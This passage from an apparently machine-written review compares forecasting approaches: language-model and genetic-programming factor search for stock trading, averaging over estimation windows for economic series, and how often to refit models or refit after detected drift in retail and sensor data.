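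Wang and Ventre then selected factors from each pool and combined them by ridge regression, with weights fitted to the training years. The table includes Alpha101, a list of formulas published in 2016, for reference. The adjusted IC is what remains after removing the part of the scores explained by five familiar characteristics, such as volatility and recent price trends. The last column shows the yearly return after costs from buying the highest-ranked stocks and betting an equal amount against the lowest-ranked ones, which largely cancels out market-wide movements.

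| Source of factors | Hours per search | Combined IC | Adjusted IC | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha101 | none | 0.0238 | 0.0237 | 2.6% |
| Genetic programming | 0.14 | 0.0165 | −0.0067 | 3.7% |
| AlphaQCM (reinforcement learning) | 8.19 | 0.0191 | 0.0175 | 3.7% |
| AlphaForge | 1.29 | 0.0138 | −0.0019 | 2.9% |
| AlphaSAGE | 0.31 | 0.0107 | −0.0025 | 2.9% |
| R&D-Agent (language model) | 10.77 | 0.0253 | 0.0011 | 6.5% |
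| AlphaAgent (language model) | 5.08 | 0.0030 | −0.0025 | 0.3% |
| QuantaAlpha (language model) | 27.90 | 0.0153 | 0.0029 | 2.7% |

No type of method was best throughout. Genetic programming took about eight minutes per search and did roughly as well as QuantaAlpha, which took 28 hours. R&D-Agent had the highest return, but nearly all of its IC came from familiar characteristics. The old public formulas had the second-highest IC and lost almost none of it in the adjustment. Factors can therefore keep working after they become widely known, at least when an analyst combines many of them.

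The ranking also differs from the one Han and colleagues found. In their own tests, QuantaAlpha had the highest IC, followed by AlphaAgent and then R&D-Agent, when all three used the same leading language model. Under Wang and Ventre's protocol, R&D-Agent came first and AlphaAgent last. The two studies used different language models, markets and forecast periods, so neither result disproves the other. But developers choose the conditions in which they test their own systems, and here the ranking changed under different conditions.

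Variety within a pool did not predict success either. In the training data, the median correlation between factors was 0.33 to 0.67 for AlphaQCM, depending on the market, and 0.01 to 0.12 for QuantaAlpha, yet AlphaQCM had the higher combined IC and return. Wood and colleagues argue that, in ensembles generally, differences between members help only if the members are also accurate enough.

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to show which method is better. The test period contains only about 23 separate stretches of 20 trading days. The table's source data imply that the daily IC typically varies by 0.1 to 0.2 around its mean. If it varies by 0.2 and the five markets are independent, the average IC has a standard error of about 0.02, almost as large as the range in the table. The uncertainty could be lower for factors whose scores change quickly, or higher because markets move together.

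Wang and Ventre also kept the same list of companies throughout, which may leave out firms that failed or dropped out of an index. Such an omission, along with the general rise in share prices, could help explain why every method earned more than 22% a year when it only bought stocks. It could also affect the long-short returns in the table, but to a lesser extent.

### What language models may already know

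Tests on past markets can also overstate how well language models perform, because the models may have read about the test period in training. Han and colleagues withheld the returns for 2022 to 2025 from the search, but the models they used, such as GPT-5.2, had probably read about some of those years. A model that has read articles about the small-company boom of 2023 could favour factors suited to it without seeing any price data. Genetic programming cannot benefit in this way, because its search uses only the prices and volumes it receives.

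The benchmark has the same problem, since its language model dates from 2026 and the test ended in October 2025. Any useful information the model may have had about those years was not enough to put the language-model systems consistently ahead. A cleaner test would freeze the factors and their weights now and measure them on future returns. Running a second copy alongside, with regularly refitted weights, would also provide the missing comparison between fixed and refitted pools.

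## Economic and retail forecasting: combining models and refitting them

Forecasters of inflation, output and retail sales also have to decide whether to rely on one model, combine several, or refit their models as new data arrive. Studies of these forecasts mostly use regressions, decision trees and neural networks, so their results don't carry over directly to evolved formulas, which tend to vary more from one fit to the next. But the studies cover far more data than the trading experiments, with almost 200 economic series and more than 40,000 series of product sales. Some also compare combining models directly with refitting them.

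### Averaging over windows in two economies

In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) tested several ways of forecasting a series one quarter ahead. Their benchmark was a single equation that predicted the next value from the latest one. They refitted it every quarter to all the data so far, but it adapted slowly because old observations kept their full weight.

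The alternatives give old data less weight. They include using a rolling window, averaging the forecasts from every possible window that ends at the present, and exponential weighting, which makes each observation count less than the one after it. In the slow version of exponential weighting, an observation's weight halves about every 13 quarters. The fast version averages three forecasts, in which the weight halves about every two, three and seven quarters.

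Eklund and colleagues also tried monitoring for breaks. Each period, the program adds up the equation's past errors and raises an alarm if the total is too far from zero. After an alarm, it waits a few periods, then moves gradually from an equation fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the alarm. The alarm threshold has to allow for repeated testing, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied independently in 40 quarters, would give at least one false alarm 87% of the time.

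In one set of simulations, the persistence of a series (how much of one period's value carries over to the next) changed at period 110 of 150. The table shows typical (root mean squared) errors from period 100 onward, as a multiple of the benchmark's.

| Method | Persistence stays at −0.6 | Rises from 0 to 0.4 | Rises from −0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Last 60 periods | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
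| Last 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Slow exponential weights | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Fast exponential weights | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.41 |

Averaging over windows raised the error by only 1% when nothing changed. After the largest change, it reduced the error by a third, while the 20-period window cut it by half. The fast exponential weights did best after the largest change and worst in the other two cases, even though this method also averages three forecasts. All three rely mostly on recent data, so averaging them gives little protection against using too few data.

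Averaging over all windows did much worse when the level of a series kept changing. In another simulation, the level shifted once every two periods on average, by up to one standard deviation of the noise in either direction. Averaging over windows had 0.46 times the benchmark's error, compared with 0.18 times for the last 20 periods and 0.13 times for the fast exponential weights. The average still gave a lot of weight to levels the series had left long before.

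Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American economic series. The table shows the mean error relative to the benchmark in each period, and the number of series for which averaging over windows was significantly better or worse than the benchmark.

| Country and period | Average over windows | Last 40 quarters | Slow exponential | Fast exponential | Average better / worse |
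|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.054 | 17 / 1 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.903 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.029 | 22 / 1 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.032 | 1.033 | 1.043 | 1.221 | 0 / 12 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 1.145 | 7 / 2 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.952 | 1.002 | 0.984 | 1.307 | 13 / 0 |

Chance alone would produce roughly two to five significant results in each direction. Averaging over windows therefore clearly helped in Britain and in the last American period, but clearly hurt in the first American period. It may have hurt there because the American data began only in 1960, so many of the windows were short and gave noisy estimates.

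The difference between the countries fits the theory that averaging over windows helps when relationships change. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones. The test used the whole history of each series, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which series would have breaks.

A few very large improvements also raised the mean British gains to 8% and 10% in the two periods, while the median series gained about 5% in both. Some methods were much riskier than one would expect from their means. In the last American period, the fast exponential weights had almost 16 times the benchmark's error on one series, while the average over windows was never more than 11% worse than the benchmark.

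Monitoring brought small gains at best, with mean errors between 0.97 and 1.01 times the benchmark's. Eklund and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from the rolling windows, the exponential weights and the average over windows. This combined forecast did about as well as the average over windows alone for Britain and slightly worse for America.

### Gains around breaks and gains in quiet periods

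These results are averages over eight to twelve years, so they do not show when the gains occurred. In *It is not structural breaks that earn average forecasts their fame*, Ulbricht (2016) studied forecasts of British inflation made with the data available at the time and found that performance around structural breaks does not explain the good record of combined forecasts.

A combination of models can have a better overall record than a single model and still do worse after a break. Suppose a test covers 40 quarters, four of which come just after a break. The single model has a squared error of 1.0 in each ordinary quarter and 4.0 in each post-break quarter, while the combination has errors of 0.8 and 5.0. Over all 40 quarters, the combination's mean squared error is 1.22, compared with 1.30 for the single model.

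| | 36 ordinary quarters | 4 quarters after the break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 |
| Combination | 28.8 | 20.0 | 48.8 |

The combination's total error is 6% lower, but its error in the quarters after the break is 25% higher. Readers who saw only the totals could easily think that the combination was more robust to breaks.

Ulbricht's finding is compatible with the British results of Eklund and colleagues. He studied one series and combined different linear models, while they averaged forecasts from one equation fitted over different windows. Combining models helps little when a break affects all of them, but averaging over windows includes some forecasts based mostly on recent data.

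### Three forecasts of British inflation

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, published in July 2026, uses fixed share, the rule that always leaves some weight on every member, to combine three forecasts of British inflation. The first forecast uses only past inflation, the second uses many economic indicators, and the third uses the tens of thousands of individual prices that statisticians collect each month to calculate inflation. The paper gives separate results for the calm years before 2020 and the volatile years after.

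The researchers summarise the prices in each of 11 spending categories. Products regularly enter and leave the data, so they cannot give the model a fixed list of prices. Each summary includes the share of prices that did not change and the average size and spread of the changes. The model, which is made of decision trees, predicts inflation from these figures.

Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation was more accurate than the one from individual prices at every horizon from 1 to 24 months. After 2020, the price-based forecast was more accurate at nearly every horizon, with the largest lead at the long ones. Before 2020, the combination was about as accurate as the forecast from past inflation, and afterwards it had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 horizons. All three forecasts come from models refitted on rolling windows, so combining improved accuracy beyond what refitting each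 model alone had achieved.

The researchers also tested whether adding the forecast based on individual prices improved a combination of the other two forecasts. They found no improvement on average before 2020 and a statistically significant one afterwards. In another test, they searched for any period, at any horizon, in which one forecast beat another, and raised the threshold to account for the many periods searched. The results supported including all three forecasts.

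A forecaster judging by average accuracy up to 2019 would have had good reason to drop the price-based forecast, just before it became useful. Fixed share kept it available with little loss of accuracy. However, the years after 2020 contain only one major surge in inflation, so the results at the 24 horizons are not independent confirmations.

Fixed share, though designed to switch quickly, also needs outcomes before it can change its weights. A forecast made in January 2021 for two years ahead can't be scored until January 2023. This delay may help explain why the weight on the price-based forecast peaked only in 2023.

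### Ten models and eight ensembles for retail sales

Retailers have to forecast many products at once, which makes the extra computation an ensemble needs easier to see. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) compared ten models and eight ensembles on two large collections of sales data, M5 and VN1. M5 contains daily sales of Walmart products in ten American shops from 2011 to 2016. VN1 contains weekly sales of about 15,000 products from 2020 to 2024, mostly by American online sellers. He tested forecasts up to 28 days ahead on M5 and up to 13 weeks ahead on VN1, each over one year.

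All ten are global models, meaning that each is trained on all the series together instead of on a single series. They include linear regression, several methods based on decision trees and several neural networks. Each ensemble takes a plain average of two to five models. Four ensembles contain the most accurate models, and the other four contain the fastest.

The table compares the best single model with some of these ensembles. Error is each forecast's typical error divided by that of a simple method that repeats past values in the training data, so lower is better. Computing time covers fitting and forecasting, with weekly refitting.

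| Forecast | M5 error | M5 computing time (hours) | VN1 error | VN1 computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.739 | 4.3 | 1.554 | 0.3 |
| Average of the 2 most accurate | 0.741 | 16.6 | 1.478 | 0.6 |
| Average of the 3 most accurate | 0.741 | 19.8 | 1.523 | 1.0 |
| Average of the 4 most accurate | 0.743 | 25.7 | 1.530 | 7.9 |
| Average of the 5 most accurate | 0.748 | 30.6 | 1.550 | 8.0 |

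On M5, the best single model was XGBoost, which applies boosting to decision trees. The best ensemble took almost four times as long and was very slightly less accurate. Its second member worked in much the same way as XGBoost, so the two probably made similar errors. On VN1, averaging the best two models reduced the error by 5% but took a little over twice the computing time. Larger ensembles were less accurate than the pair on VN1 and no better on M5.

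Ensembles did somewhat better on M5 when Zanotti scored the range of likely sales instead of a single number. An average of four models scored 2% better than XGBoost but took six times as much computing time. But on VN1, the best single model also gave the best ranges. So an ensemble is not always the better choice, even when the forecaster needs to know how uncertain a forecast is.

Zanotti chose the "most accurate" models by their results in the test year. The best single model was also identified in hindsight, so the table doesn't show how well a forecaster choosing in advance would have done. A model's speed is easier to know beforehand than its accuracy. On M5, an average of the five fastest models had an error of 0.750, while the eight single models averaged 0.805. This ensemble protected against an unlucky choice of model, although it was slightly worse than the best model and took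 five times as long.

Choosing models only by speed can also produce a bad ensemble. On M5, the two fastest models had errors of 0.760 and 0.926, and averaging their forecasts gave an error of 0.798, worse than the better model alone. On VN1, Zanotti reports very large errors for the ensembles of fast models, but these results are best left aside because they are inconsistent with the individual models' errors. The two fastest models had errors of 6.535 and 1.898, so a plain average of their forecasts should have an error of at most about 4.22 over the same series, but the reported error is 5.694.

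### Refitting less often

A companion study, *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), tested how often the ten single models need refitting. The intervals ranged from one week to one year, and the one-year interval meant fitting the model once and never updating it during the test. A model that isn't refitted still receives the latest sales as inputs, so its forecasts can follow a rise in demand even though its internal settings stay the same.

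For most models, going a year without refitting raised the error of the sales forecasts by less than 5%. On M5, the differences between refitting intervals were not statistically significant, while on VN1, refitting less often was significantly better than refitting every week. Rare refitting affected forecast ranges more, making their scores up to 5% or 6% worse on M5. Zanotti suggests refitting about once a month if the ranges matter, and possibly less often otherwise.

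Refitting less often also saved a lot of computing. He estimated the cost for a retailer roughly the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products and 5,000 shops, at $3.50 per hour of computing.

| Average cost of forecasting | Refitting every week | Never refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, daily data | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Single model, weekly data | $250,000 | $15,000 |
| Ensemble, daily data | $2,250,000 | $500,000 |

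In the study of ensembles, an ensemble that is never refitted takes less computing on daily data than an average single model refitted every week. The ensembles of accurate models lost almost no accuracy on M5 when they were refitted less often. The ensembles of fast models lost less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1, even when they were never refitted. A retailer with a limited computing budget could therefore combine more models by refitting them less often.

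Refitting matters less in this test than it might elsewhere, because each refit uses all the data so far and each M5 series has at least two years of history before the test. Another week adds at most 1% more data, so refitting usually changes the model little. With a rolling window of a few months, each refit would also drop old data and could change the model much more. Zanotti also notes that demand was fairly stable in both data sets. These studies therefore support infrequent refitting when conditions are stable, but they provide little evidence about what to do after a break.

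### Steadier forecasts

Frequent refitting can also change forecasts for no useful reason. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much a forecast for the same date changes when one more observation arrives. If a shop expects to sell 100 units next Friday and revises this to 110 a day later, the change is about 9.5% of the average of the two forecasts. Large revisions can force a company to change its orders and delivery plans.

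He added a third collection to M5 and VN1, with daily series from finance, industry and other fields. When he refitted global models less often, their forecasts generally became steadier or stayed as steady. Accuracy changed little, and some neural networks became more accurate on the new collection. The gain in steadiness was smaller for forecast ranges, and mostly absent on daily data.

Unlike global models, models fitted to one series at a time became steadily less accurate as they were refitted less often, although their forecasts also became more stable. Zanotti tested two standard methods of this kind, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. He suggests that learning from many series makes a global model less sensitive to new observations in any one of them.

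This difference matters for symbolic regression because researchers often fit an evolved formula to a single series, without thousands of related series to keep its constants stable. The results for exponential smoothing and ARIMA are therefore probably a better guide to how well such a formula would hold up over time, though neither method uses a random search to find its structure.

### Refitting after a detected change

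A program can refit a model when it detects a change in the inputs or in the forecast errors, instead of refitting on a schedule. Inputs can be checked immediately, while errors can be measured only after the outcomes are known. But a change in the inputs (covariate shift) does not always make the forecasts worse, and a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome (concept drift) can leave the inputs looking the same.

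In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, Shikhman (2026) tested a monitor that uses only the model's inputs. The monitor estimates how likely the latest inputs are under the current distribution and under the distribution at the last refit. The average logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods measures how far apart the distributions are. The program refits the model when this measure rises more than two standard deviations above its recent average.

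On four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, he compared this method with refitting at every step. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Data | Loss, refitting at every step | Loss, refitting after an alarm | Refits after alarms, as a share of steps |
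|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drift | 0.5587 | 0.5613 | 15.0% |
| Direction of the US share market | 0.6984 | 0.7016 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.6455 | 0.6377 | 2.7% |
| Normal and abnormal heartbeats | 0.1293 | 0.3224 | 1.5% |

For the first three data sets, the monitor gave almost the same loss, or a slightly lower one, with far fewer refits. On the share-market data, both methods did worse than always predicting a 50% chance, which would have given a loss of 0.693. The table has no results for a model that was never refitted, so it does not show how many of the remaining refits were useful.

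The method failed on the heartbeat data. A loss of 0.1293 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 88%, and a loss of 0.3224 to about 72%. Shikhman attributes the failure to changes in how the measurements relate to abnormal heartbeats, which the monitor may not detect if the overall distribution of measurements stays similar.

### How much new data a refit needs

After an alarm, the program still has to decide when it has enough new data to refit. If it refits too early, the new model may mostly fit noise, but until it refits, it keeps using an outdated model.

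A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the change. For a linear formula with *p* constants fitted to *n* new observations, the uncertainty in the constants raises the expected squared error by about *p*σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the old formula's bias after the change adds *d* to the squared error. A new formula is then better on average once

*n* > *p*σ²/*d*

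A formula with six constants is worth refitting about six observations after a change that adds an error as large as the noise variance. If the change adds only a tenth as much error, refitting is worthwhile only after about 60 observations, which is two months of daily data but 15 years of quarterly data. Evolved formulas usually require more observations, because the search also has to find their structure.

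*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) presents CALIPER, a method for estimating from the data how much is needed after a change before refitting a model. CALIPER checks whether similar situations since the change have led to similar next values. To do this, it repeatedly predicts the latest value with a small regression that gives more weight to similar past situations. It refits the main model once there are enough of these situations and focusing more closely on them consistently reduces the error.

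The researchers tested CALIPER on recordings of human movement, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. They compared it with refitting on a fixed number of new observations (128, 512 or 2,048). No fixed number was best on every data set. For one type of neural network, 512 observations gave the best result of the three on the chemical plant but the worst on human movement. CALIPER usually came close to or beat the best fixed number, and the researchers didn't have to tune it for each data set.

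Fujiwara and colleagues also compared refitting with making a small update to the same model after every observation. The table shows the squared error for two types of neural network with the better of two methods for detecting change.

| Data | Simple network, refitted | Simple network, small updates | Transformer, refitted | Transformer, small updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 7.1 | 412.6 | 11.0 | 22.1 |
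| Chemical plant | 1.76 | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.38 |
| Car sensors | 2.08 | 2.41 | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| Chaotic systems | 0.43 | 71.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Refitting was better in seven of the eight comparisons. The very large errors from small updates suggest that the updates sometimes became unstable. These data come from sensors and simulations that can supply thousands of observations, whereas economic series are rarely that long. Even the smallest fixed number, 128 observations, would take more than ten years to collect from monthly data. An economist often cannot wait that long for a good new model, so averaging over windows is useful.

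Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, used a simpler rule. A program called PELT divides the training data into segments whose values stay close to the segment's average, with a penalty for each extra segment. They then fitted a model only to the last segment and compared it with one fitted to all the training data.

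This reduced a neural network's mean absolute error by 27%, from 0.244 to 0.178, on data for an office building's electricity use. The 44% given in the study's summary is the reduction for its artificial financial data. A linear model improved more on the building data, but its second version also had more inputs.

Both models stayed unchanged during the test, so the experiment shows that dropping old data can help, but not that refitting after an alarm is better than refitting every month. Shikhman's comparison is more direct, but its schedule refits at every step. A monthly schedule would be harder to beat, since Zanotti's results suggest that it can save most of the computing without a monitor.

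### Keeping forecasters for conditions that return

Refitting on new data can erase what a model learned about earlier conditions. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) addresses this with a pool of separate forecasters for different conditions. When new data arrive, the program uses the forecaster trained on the most similar data and trains it further. If the new data are too different from what any forecaster was trained on, the program copies the nearest forecaster and trains the copy instead. It also removes outdated forecasters so that the pool does not keep growing.

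This approach is closer to the stored formulas in DyFor than to an average, because it mostly relies on one forecaster at a time. When a familiar pattern such as holiday shopping returns, it can adjust quickly because a suitable forecaster already exists, whereas an average would still give weight to forecasters trained on ordinary weeks. But the program has to classify the conditions correctly. If two situations look alike but lead to different outcomes, it may choose the wrong forecaster, while an average would at least include the right one.

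The pool and fixed share also use different evidence. The pool compares recent data with stored data, so it can switch before any forecast errors are available. Fixed share uses only forecast errors, which aren't known until outcomes arrive, so it is slower but can react to a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. A program could use both, for example by starting with weights based on similarity and correcting them as outcomes arrive.

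### Why frequent replacement can be costly and rare refitting harmless

In the trading experiment, replacing the rule every day turned a profit before costs into a loss. In the retail studies, leaving a model unchanged for a year did little harm. Both results can be right because the data, models and decisions are so different.

Refitting helps only if the relationship has changed enough for new data to improve the model. Retail demand was fairly stable in Zanotti's tests, and the models already received recent sales as inputs. In the trading experiment, one new day of prices rarely gave much evidence that the market had changed, but the program still ran a completely new search.

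The searches also produced less stable results than Zanotti's models. The M5 data include more than 28,000 series of at least 730 days each, or over 20 million observations, so refitting after one week usually gives similar forecasts. Replacing the trading rule daily meant drawing a new formula from an unstable search about 250 times a year.

The cost of acting on a new model also matters. If a retailer's forecast rises from 100 units to 102, the shop can order two more. But a small change in a trading rule could make an investor sell everything, which during the test years cost about as much as the index earned in five average trading days. Computing is a major part of the retailer's cost of refitting, and large revisions to orders can add to it.

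An analyst can therefore refit often without acting on every new result. For example, an investor can use the vote with inertia, and a retailer can average the new forecast with the previous one to avoid sudden changes in orders. Both methods delay the response when conditions really have changed.

Infrequent refitting is much riskier when the relationship being modelled changes quickly. In Shikhman's heartbeat test, the model no longer detected abnormal heartbeats reliably, and the saving in computing did little to make up for that.
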